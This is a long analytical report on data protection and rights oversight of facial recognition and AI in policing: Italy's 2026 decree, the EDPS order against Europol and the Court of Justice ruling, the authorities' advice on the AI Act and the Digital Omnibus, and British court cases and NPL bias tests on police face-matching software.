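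The draft also caused a dispute between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, and drew a warning from the EU. Ministers approved an amended version on 4 August (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). The main changes concerned the collection of biometric data in public places (Il Post, *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica*, 2026). The amended version kept the basic design but added safeguards, according to Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026). Both a prosecutor and a judge would check the use of the technology, the police could not keep a permanent biometric archive, and the Garante would have a stronger role.

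These additions meet much of what the authority asked for in 2021, at least on police discretion. The opinion was not the only cause, since the government made its last concessions after pressure from Brussels and from its own coalition.

On 10 September the decree was still awaiting publication in the official gazette, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. It required the police to delete images and data collected without authorisation, but allowed an exception that it did not define precisely. Parliament's ban on cities and private operators installing facial recognition cameras in public places runs until the end of 2027, whatever the decree allows the police to do.

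## The European Union: an overridden order to Europol and advice on the AI Act

In January 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to sort or erase data it held. Europol did not contest the order, so it became final, and no judge has ever ruled on it, whereas Austrian judges spent five years on the job-seeker ban before the data protection authority lost. Five months after the order, the EU's legislators passed rules that let Europol keep much of that data. The Supervisor sued, and in November 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that he had no right to bring the case.

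The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, oversees EU institutions and agencies much as a national data protection authority oversees ministries. He also advises on draft EU laws and, according to his office, acts as the market surveillance authority for EU bodies under the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which national ministers meet, jointly appoint him. He can give binding orders to an agency such as Europol, but he can only advise the Parliament and the Council, which write Europol's rules.

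### Data on people in no category

Europol's officers cannot arrest anyone. They mostly analyse data sent by national police forces, and a single contribution may hold everything on a seized phone or server. Under the 2016 Europol regulation, the agency could analyse data only about people in certain categories, and each person's category had to be determined individually. IT Pro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices* mentions suspects, convicted criminals and suspected witnesses among these categories.

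If Dutch police send Europol the contents of a drug dealer's phone, Europol may keep the messages from his supplier, who is a suspect. The phone also holds messages from his dentist, his daughter's teacher and his football teammates, which Europol may not keep unless the senders fit a permitted category. But Europol doesn't know which contact is the supplier until someone has gone through the phone. Privacy experts who spoke to IT Pro had some sympathy with the agency because it had so much material to sort, though the quantity also looked to some like "mass surveillance".

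PYMNTS's *Europol Faces New EU Data Probe* describes the data as belonging to people with no links to criminal activity. This is slightly overstated, because Europol had not established a link for these people and some of them may have had one.

Nobody can read datasets of this size by hand, so analysts depend on software to extract names, numbers and connections. Large stores of police data are also useful for training machine-learning models. The Supervisor's order concerned how long Europol could store the data, not any particular model. The regulation that overrode it relaxed the storage rules and also allowed Europol to use personal data in research and innovation projects, which can include developing and training algorithms.

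### The order of January 2022

*Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 8 May 2025*, by an adviser to the Court of Justice, gives the fullest account of the dispute (Campos Sánchez-Bordona, 2025). The Supervisor opened an inquiry on his own initiative and formally admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol responded with an action plan, but the Supervisor concluded that the plan did not solve the problem, because the agency would go on storing datasets it had not categorised.

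After earlier admonishing Europol, he ordered it on 3 January 2022 to categorise new data within six months of receiving it. Europol had 12 months to categorise the data it already held and had to erase whatever it had not categorised by then.

The six-month limit was debatable. The 2016 regulation set no time limit for this stage of the work, so the Supervisor applied by analogy the limit in a neighbouring provision, which let Europol hold data briefly while it checked whether the data was relevant to its tasks. Europol could hardly claim that the regulation let it store the data forever, but legislators could reasonably think that they should set the limit.

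### Articles 74a and 74b

A bill to widen Europol's powers had been under negotiation since December 2020. The Supervisor had given his opinion on it in 2021, welcoming it with some reservations. At that point the bill contained nothing about the datasets Europol already held.

On 19 January 2022, 16 days after the order, national delegations in the Council welcomed the idea of a new article on this subject, proposed by France, which then chaired the Council's meetings. A Council document of 24 January explains that the Supervisor's decision "could have operational consequences" for Europol and that the article would clarify the position of the data in light of that decision. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament added the provisions on 1 February. The two institutions adopted the regulation on 8 June, and it took effect on 28 June.

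| | Supervisor's order | Amended Europol regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for sorting data that Europol already held | 3 January 2023 | 18 months from 28 June 2022, with a possible extension |
| Old data about people who fit no category | Erase it | Europol may use it to support an ongoing criminal investigation, with authorisation |

Article 74a contains the permission to keep using old data, and Article 74b contains the longer deadline. Wahl (2023) explains in *General Court* that the two provisions let member states authorise Europol after the fact to process large datasets they had already sent it. If the Dutch police had sent Europol the dealer's phone in 2021, the order would have required it to delete the dentist's messages by January 2023. Under the new rules, Europol could keep them unsorted until the end of 2023 or longer, and the Dutch authorities could then allow it to use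 the whole phone for as long as their investigation lasted.

The order did have some effect. When the Supervisor asked in July 2022 whether Europol was still following it, the agency replied that it was carrying out certain points and had deleted some contributions. It would not say what would happen on 3 January 2023, the deadline for the old data.

Legislators often change the rules that regulators apply, and Europol's supporters had a practical argument, since erasing a dataset during a murder investigation may destroy evidence. The Supervisor did not dispute the legislators' right to set longer limits, and he told the Court of Justice that he would have had no objection if the new rules had applied only to the future. He objected because they legalised storage that he had already found unlawful and had ordered Europol to end. Ontario's Bill 97 changed the province's freedom-of-information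 law in much the same way.

The legislators could have given Europol more time for new data and let it apply to the Supervisor for extensions on particular old datasets. That would have protected live investigations while leaving the order in place for everything else. Instead, they chose a general rule and gave the decision on old data to the police forces that had supplied it.

### Who may challenge an EU law

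The Supervisor went to court on 16 September 2022. His office said in a press release, quoted in Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, that the two provisions threatened its independence and seriously undermined "legal certainty for individuals' personal data".

The judges never decided whether the provisions were lawful, because they first had to decide whether the Supervisor had standing to sue. Article 263 of the EU's main treaty sorts those who want to annul an EU law into three groups. The member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any law without showing that it affects them. The Court of Auditors, the European Central Bank and the Committee of the Regions can sue to protect their own powers. Everyone else must normally show that a law concerns them directly and individually.

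The Supervisor is not on either list of institutions, but he argued that the judges should let him sue anyway, as they had once done for the Parliament. The treaty of the time gave the Parliament no right to sue, but in 1990 the Court of Justice allowed it to sue to defend its own powers because nothing else protected them. The Supervisor said that his independence, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees, needed the same protection. He warned that if legislators can cancel his decisions, he might start avoiding decisions they would dislike, a risk he called "anticipatory obedience".

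The Council replied that he could then challenge any data protection law, which would make such laws difficult to change. The Commission thought that every other EU agency could demand the same right.

#### The General Court

On 6 September 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case without examining the provisions themselves. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023), the judges treated the Supervisor like any company or private person, so he had to show that Articles 74a and 74b directly affected his legal position. They concluded that he could not, because the legislators had changed the law he enforces but not his powers to enforce it.

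The judges also refused to let the Supervisor rely on the fact that his order had been overridden, since an administrative decision cannot limit what legislators may enact. The new provisions left Europol some choice over what to do with the data, so any harm to the Supervisor would come from Europol's later decisions.

The first reason is logically coherent but leaves out most of what the Supervisor had lost. After June 2022 he could still issue orders, but this one no longer had its full effect. An oversight body keeps its powers only formally if the people it supervises can get a friendly legislature to cancel its orders.

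#### The Advocate General

The Supervisor appealed. In May 2025 Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, whose published opinions advise the judges but do not bind them, recommended that they uphold one of the Supervisor's two grounds of appeal.

He rejected the comparison with the Parliament. The Supervisor is an EU body but not an EU institution, and the treaty's drafters could have added the Supervisor to the list, as they did the Committee of the Regions. Moreover, in 1990 the Parliament had no effective way to sue, whereas the Supervisor could use the ordinary route open to companies and individuals.

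But the Advocate General thought that the Supervisor clearly qualified under that ordinary route. The negotiating papers showed that Articles 74a and 74b were a "tailored" response to a single decision by a single authority, and the deadline for Europol to challenge that decision had passed. He found it hard to see whom such rules concerned if not the Supervisor. He also rejected the argument about Europol's freedom of choice, because that freedom was permission to disregard the order, and by August 2022 Europol had stopped carrying out part of it.

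The Advocate General thought the General Court had confused two questions. To decide whether a case may go ahead, judges need only ask whether the applicant has plausibly explained how the law affects him. Whether the law violated the applicant's independence is a later question, and the Advocate General was not sure that it did. He wrote that legislators do not generally infringe an authority's independence by changing the rules it applies. He wanted to send the case back to the General Court for a full hearing on whether this law had done so.

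This seems the better view. It would have let an overseer sue only when legislators had set out to override one of its own final orders. That happens rarely, so the Council's fear of endless lawsuits looks exaggerated.

#### The ruling of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, more than four years after the Supervisor had gone to court, the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, emphasises that the judges did not regard the Supervisor as a constitutional organ of the EU and considered his mandate limited. According to Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, the Court held that he must show that a law directly affects his own legal position, and found that he had formally lost none of his powers.

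Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital rights blog, is right that the ruling leaves the Supervisor unable to go to court when legislators change the law to undo one of the Supervisor's orders. This is worrying, but he exaggerates when he concludes in his title that the ruling makes the Supervisor "meaningless", because Europol and every other EU body must still obey the Supervisor's orders as long as the law stays the same.

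The Court did not decide whether Articles 74a and 74b are valid, or whether Europol's use of the old data respects fundamental rights, as Alexandersson also points out. The Parliament, the Council, the Commission and national governments can challenge an EU law without conditions. The Parliament and the Council passed this one, the Commission defended it in court, and the national governments' police forces sent Europol the data.

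Someone whose messages Europol holds could still complain to the Supervisor and, if he rejected the complaint because of the new rules, ask a court to find those rules invalid. But the dentist in the example would first have to learn that Europol had the phone. Organisations with more resources can complain too. In July 2026 Front-Lex, a migration campaign group, asked the Supervisor to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). The complaint followed a journalistic investigation into Europol.

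The rules may soon change again. In September, Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reported on a plan to give Europol much wider access to personal data about current and potential cross-border investigations, as part of a larger effort to expand AI in policing. The Supervisor can advise on the plan, but if he later orders Europol to stop a practice, the agency's allies in the Council now know that he cannot sue them for reversing the order.

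### The 2021 call to ban face recognition in public places

The Supervisor could only advise on the AI Act. He did so together with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the member states' data protection authorities. They had much more influence than Ontario's commissioners had on Bill 194, although they did not get their most important request.

The Commission's draft of the Act, published in April 2021, banned the police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other bodily features, with three exceptions. In June, the authorities' Joint Opinion 5/2021 asked for a ban without exceptions that would cover every user and purpose, and include recognition by gait, voice or fingerprints as well as faces. Andrea Jelinek, who then chaired the Board, and Wiewiórowski warned in a statement that such systems would mean "the end of anonymity" in public places.

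They argued, as the Italian authority had about SARI two months earlier, that a camera looking for a few people has to scan everyone. They also thought it made little sense to treat only live recognition as dangerous. The police can do just as much harm to a political movement by filming a demonstration and identifying everyone in it a week later, and people who expect this may stay at home.

The European Parliament agreed with them about live recognition and voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions. National governments wanted to keep the exceptions and largely succeeded in the final negotiations that December.

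| Practice | What the authorities asked for in 2021 | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify people live in public places | Ban | Ban, with three exceptions |
| Companies or other agencies do the same | Ban | No ban in the Act, though the GDPR restricts it |
| Police identify people in recorded footage | Ban | Allowed as a high-risk use, usually with a judge's or similar authority's approval within 48 hours |
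| Software sorts people by ethnicity, politics or sexual orientation from their bodily features | Ban | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work |
| Software infers emotions | Ban, except for some uses such as health | Ban only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

The first exception for live recognition allows the police to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. The second covers a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, and a real threat of a terrorist attack. The third allows the police to look for suspects in crimes on a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

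These conditions are strict by the standards of police law. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in urgent cases the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, search only for specific people, and notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. They can use live recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it, which is why the Italian government needed its 2026 decree.

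The safeguards do not answer the authorities' basic objection, because a camera looking for a kidnapped child still scans everyone else. Defenders of the exceptions can reply that most people would accept that for the sake of the child. It is harder for them to answer the concern that the exceptions will expand. Once a city has bought the cameras for this purpose, adding a crime to the list is easy, and a legislature can do it by its own vote.

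The advice still had some effect. The final Act bans more than the Commission had proposed, including some uses of emotion recognition and building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, as Clearview did. Data protection authorities also have a right to be told about each live use.

### Article 77: access for rights bodies

The AI Act requires documentation for high-risk AI, and Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to it. These rules matter for government AI because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, many kinds of police work, and handling asylum claims.

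A body qualifies if it is a national public authority that supervises or enforces EU law on fundamental rights, including the law against discrimination. Data protection authorities and equality bodies clearly qualify. Each member state had to publish a list of its qualifying bodies by November 2024, and these lists can be broad. Ireland named nine bodies, including its data protection commission, its human rights and equality commission and its ombudsman. An ombudsman who looks only at whether officials behaved decently, rather than at rights under EU law, may have a weaker claim.

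A body on the list can demand any documentation created or kept under the Act that it needs to do its job. For a high-risk system, that should include a description of the design and training data, and the results of accuracy tests, including results for particular groups of people. A public agency that uses such a system must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. An equality body that suspected a benefits agency's software of wrongly rejecting immigrants could therefore read the developer's error rates. The Dutch human rights institute had to ask the tax office for raw data and calculate the differences itself, years after the harm.

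In the original Act, the rights body requested the files itself and informed the market surveillance authority. Under the version amended in 2026, it sends the request to that authority, which holds or can obtain the files. This may help a small equality body, which can write to one office instead of a dozen software companies, but it also makes the body depend on how quickly the authority works. The authority would also organise any technical test.

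The right has other limits. Recipients must keep the material confidential. Software that only follows fixed rules, such as Robodebt, may fall outside the Act, so there would be no documents to request. Article 77 applies from August 2026, but most of the duties that would produce the documents now start later.

Under the Act, the Supervisor is himself the market surveillance authority for Europol and other EU agencies, so he does not need Article 77. The 2022 order concerned only personal data, but he will also oversee Europol's high-risk AI systems once the Act's duties for them begin.

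### Joint Opinion 1/2026 and the Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems had started. In their Joint Opinion 1/2026, published two months later, the Board and the Supervisor supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply, but not at the expense of fundamental rights.

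| Request in the joint opinion | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the duty to register systems on the high-risk list that a provider considers exempt | The duty stays | Accepted |
| Strengthen cooperation between rights bodies and market surveillance authorities, but protect the rights bodies' independence and powers | Requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must cooperate with the rights bodies | Accepted in part |
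| Keep the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, and delay the rest as little as possible | 16 more months for the listed high-risk uses | Rejected |

#### Registration

The first request concerned an exemption from the rules. A company that sells software for one of the listed uses can decide that its product is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares files for an official who makes the decision. The company then avoids most of the duties, but the 2024 Act required it to enter the product in an EU database and briefly explain its reasoning.

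The Commission wanted to drop this entry as needless paperwork. The authorities answered that this would give companies a reason to claim the exemption wrongly, since nobody outside would know they had done so. Dutch auditors had seen the same incentive for government organisations to rate their own systems as low-risk.

The Council restored the duty in its negotiating position in March 2026, and the final law contains it. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* (2026) lists the registration requirement among the matters that the law changes. This looks like a success for advice, but the authorities were not the only ones to object to the Commission's plan, and keeping a short database entry was a small concession for the legislators.

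#### The role of rights bodies

The result of the second request is less clear. The authorities welcomed closer cooperation and the idea of a single contact point. But they worried that a market surveillance authority might decide which requests deserved an answer, so they wanted the text to describe its role more clearly.

The final law follows the single-contact model they supported. Since 2024, the Act's preamble has stated that the Act does not affect the tasks, powers and independence of rights bodies. A data protection authority can therefore still use the GDPR to demand the same files directly from a ministry, regardless of the market surveillance authority's view. An equality body without such powers has no other way to get them. The problem is smaller for police, migration and border systems, because the Act requires countries to assign market surveillance to the data protection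 authority or to a body that meets the same standards of independence.

#### The delay

The third request failed completely. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin some months after the technical standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The legislators removed the link to the standards and made the latest date the start date. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are finished early.

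The listed uses got 16 extra months, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery got 12, according to an independent information site on the Act. The official reasons were that standards were missing and national offices were not ready. These reasons were genuine, and the data protection authorities accepted them, questioning only whether every duty had to wait. A ministry, for example, seems not to need a European technical standard before telling people that AI helped to decide their case.

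The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law partly tightened the rules by adding two prohibited practices. But it also extended the legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find bias in AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Board and the Supervisor had wanted to limit such use to cases where the bias could do serious harm.

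For people who deal with government AI, the delay probably matters most. The ban on live face recognition has applied since February 2025, but the postponed duties include approval by a judge or similar authority when police search recorded footage, public agencies' assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, and developers' accuracy tests. An equality body can use Article 77 to ask for a benefits system's error rates, but nobody is required to have measured them until December 2027. The 2024 Act set an even later deadline, August 2030, for systems that public authorities were already using before the duties began.

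## Britain: police facial recognition in the courts

Britain is not bound by the EU's AI Act and has no specific law on police use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police began testing it on the public in 2017, relying on data protection law, an official code on surveillance cameras and its own policies. Campaigners have since taken two forces to court, and oversight bodies joined both cases. The Court of Appeal found the South Wales rules too vague in 2020. In 2026 the High Court upheld the more detailed rules of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met).

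While the second case was under way, it became public that tests had found a separate problem, bias in the software police use to search old custody photographs. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had known of a potential bias for about 20 months before it told the data protection authority.

### How a live match works

British police mount cameras on a van or a post, and software compares passing faces with a watchlist, as Italy's SARI Real Time was designed to do. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in the South Wales case, *R (on the application of Edward Bridges)* (2020), the software gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to have the person stopped. If no score passes the threshold, the software immediately deletes the person's face data. South Wales Police took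 most of its watchlist pictures from its own custody photographs, whereas Clearview AI took its pictures from the web.

Lowering the threshold means police miss fewer wanted people but stop more innocent ones. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but most systems let the police change it. If the software wrongly matches only one passer-by in 10,000, scanning 100,000 shoppers will still produce ten false alerts, possibly more than the number of wanted people among them.

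The same threshold can also produce more false matches for one ethnic group than for another. If the software is better at telling white faces apart than Black faces, two Black strangers will tend to get a higher similarity score than two white strangers, and the software will wrongly match more Black people. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes, but the police then miss more of the people they are looking for.

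### The overseers and their powers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, can audit police forces and order them to change or stop their use of personal data. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner has much less power. Under a 2012 statute, the commissioner encourages forces to follow the official camera code, reviews how the code works and gives advice that forces need not follow. William Webster now holds both this post and that of Biometrics Commissioner.

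The Equality Act 2006 allows the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) to start a judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully, or to intervene in a case that someone else has brought. Interveners present arguments to the judges, but they are not parties and generally have to work with the parties' claims. The EHRC also enforces the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups.

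### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, came close to South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. On the shopping street, the police had about 900 people on their watchlists. The software produced ten possible matches there, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. Across about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in.

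Bridges, supported by the campaign group Liberty, asked the courts to declare the trial unlawful. The Information Commissioner and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner intervened in the lower court, which dismissed his claim in 2019, and on appeal. The elected Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales also sent the appeal judges written submissions.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of Bridges' five grounds of appeal, according to its press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges)* (2020). The first was that there were no clear rules on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. One of the force's watchlist categories was people of possible interest for intelligence purposes, which could cover almost anyone. The rules that the judges found insufficient included the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's code,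 so his advice is unlikely to have solved the problem.

The second successful ground concerned the data protection impact assessment, in which South Wales Police wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to private life. The third was that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of bias, but the duty still required the force to check.

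Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the possible benefits were great and the effect on him minor. They did not need to decide another ground, about a policy document. They declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology, and the force did not appeal. A police force could therefore keep using it if it wrote clearer rules, properly assessed the effect on privacy and had the software tested.

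The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, carried out the test. In 2021 the Met received Home Office funding to examine the accuracy and fairness of facial recognition, including live use (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The Home Office says the testing was for both the Met and South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal had found this kind of enquiry missing.

The ICO welcomed the judgment as "a useful step" but said that public trust required a clear legal framework (ICO, 2020). Parliament did not pass one. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. British forces expanded their use while the Italian data protection authority's refusal kept police cameras in Italy switched off as politicians there decided on a law.

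### The case against the Metropolitan Police

In February 2024, Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, began a judicial review that May.

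The Met revised its policy in September 2024, and the case then concerned the revised version. In August 2025 the EHRC got permission to intervene. It accepted that the technology could be useful but argued that the Met's policy was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights (Local Government Lawyer, *Met Police use of facial recognition technology must comply with human rights*). John Kirkpatrick, the EHRC's chief executive, told The Independent that the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly required clear rules, so that police used the cameras only where necessary.

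Both claimants accepted that the police could use live facial recognition in principle. They argued that the policy let officers put cameras almost anywhere busy in London and left them too much choice about whom to look for, as in South Wales. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Its official summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), gives three situations in which the Met's policy allows the cameras:

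- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be;
- to protect major events and important infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present.

The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment after weighing its effects, including whether it might discourage protest. The claimants objected that officers could identify hotspots from "operational experience", which sounded like intuition. The judges took the phrase to mean the Met's accumulated knowledge, applied alongside crime data. They added that the number of passers-by was not a criterion, and that many busy areas were not hotspots while quiet ones could be.

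The Bridges ruling had a lasting effect, because the Met had written down most of what the Court of Appeal found missing in South Wales. But the rules that now protect Londoners are the Met's own, and it can loosen them without a vote in Parliament. Someone would then have to go to court again to challenge the change.

The High Court did not decide whether live facial recognition works or whether the policy is proportionate. It did not rule on the equality duty either, because the claimants made no claim under it. They raised concerns about ethnic minorities, but these did not persuade the judges that the policy was unlawful. Bridges had won the argument about bias under the equality duty, and the EHRC's job includes enforcing that duty. The EHRC could have tried to bring an equality duty claim in its own name. It intervened instead, so it had to support a narrower case about discretion,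 and it lost along with the claimants. Big Brother Watch then asked supporters to help pay for an appeal.

### Bias in the national police database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime. Software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the NPL's tests of this software, which comes from a different company than the live system the NPL tested for the Met.

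For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the NPL photographed 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. It added their pictures to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, to see whether the software found them, and 3,914 searches for people who were not, where any result was a false match.

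With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the person is absent. The table shows the results as the NPL lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70. The last four columns give the share of searches for absent people that produced at least one false match.

| Threshold | Found the right person | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
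|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white woman who was not in it. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so a test that compared ethnic groups without separating the sexes would have hidden how high the rate was for Black women. The software also performed worse on young people than on those over 41. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software then missed 13% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 2% of the Asian people.

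The Home Office and police chiefs have refused to say which threshold the police use, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

A false match can harm another person whose custody photograph is in the database, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect. The NPL's figures do not show how often this happens in practice, because its pictures were mostly clear, whereas police often have a blurred frame from a security camera. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives a wrong face more chances to score highly. The NPL also calculated that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the bias in the software.

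### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates come from ministers' answers to Parliament in the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2025) and *Police* (2026). The account of the police chiefs' decisions comes from documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

| Date | What happened |
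|---|---|
| March 2024 | The NPL shared draft findings that showed a potential bias with the Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learned of the bias, and their national council had the threshold raised |
| October 2024 | Ministers learned of the bias; the council reversed the higher threshold |
| April 2025 | The NPL delivered its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learned of the bias |
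| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office published the results |

The council reversed its decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 possible matches to about 3,500. The police had a reason to complain, since poor pictures of the right person score lower than the NPL's clear ones, and some of the lost matches were presumably correct. But the council's own documents recorded that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, so it knew when it reversed the decision that the errors would fall more heavily on women, Black people and the young.

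The ICO did not know about this when the council made its choice. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police forces must report breaches of personal data, such as leaks, but a test showing that software makes more mistakes with Black faces is not such a breach, so the government broke no duty to notify.

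If there had been a duty to report test results, the ICO would have known about the bias by October 2024 at the latest. It could then have asked the police chiefs to justify the lower threshold and ordered changes if their answer was poor. Instead, it was still discussing the bias with the Home Office in March 2026, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

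These events also show a limit of the equality duty that Bridges had relied on. The duty requires public bodies to consider the effect on protected groups, but not to remove it. South Wales Police lost because it had not checked whether its software was biased. The Home Office did check, through a thorough independent test, but the police kept using the biased setting afterwards. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, doubted that convenience would be a good enough reason in court for doing so. Nobody has tested this in a case about the database.

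### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The Home Office's main defence was that people check every result. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review each match, and both must treat it as a lead that needs other evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches, although nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine these searches and find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that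 some of the pictures users submitted were blurred, and that the police still held custody photographs they should have deleted. People in those photographs could still come up as suspects.

The ICO had also looked for weaknesses of this kind. It audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. In March 2026 the ICO also reported that Essex Police had paused its live cameras because of a risk of bias. The pause was a quicker result than either court case achieved, though the force can restart the cameras when it is satisfied with the system.

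The Home Office has bought a replacement for the database software. Tests showed that the replacement can work without a significant difference between groups. The department expected to bring it into use in 2026, but said in November that forces would be able to roll it out from 2027, three years after the first draft findings.

### The case for the cameras

The police defend facial recognition mainly by pointing to arrests. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, credited it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).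 That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. Some of those arrested were wanted for rape or kidnap, and one registered sex offender later got a two-year prison sentence.

The Met also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%. This comparison does not show how much the cameras contributed, because crime may have fallen elsewhere too. The arrests are better evidence, although police might have found some of these people anyway.

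Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that the police will fail if they cannot keep up with criminals' use of technology. He plans to bring the fixed cameras to the West End and Soho. His argument is strong for a police chief with a tight budget, since the technology lets a few officers look for hundreds of wanted people at once. But it only supports having the technology, and the two court cases were about who decides where to use it and whom to look for.

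### The planned law and regulator

The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework the day it published the database tests. The ICO supported clearer rules in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) but wanted data protection law to stay central. On 4 November 2026 the government replied that it intends to legislate. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), a single independent body would take over and expand the functions of existing overseers, and could monitor compliance and enforce standards. The law would cover other public bodies as well as the police.

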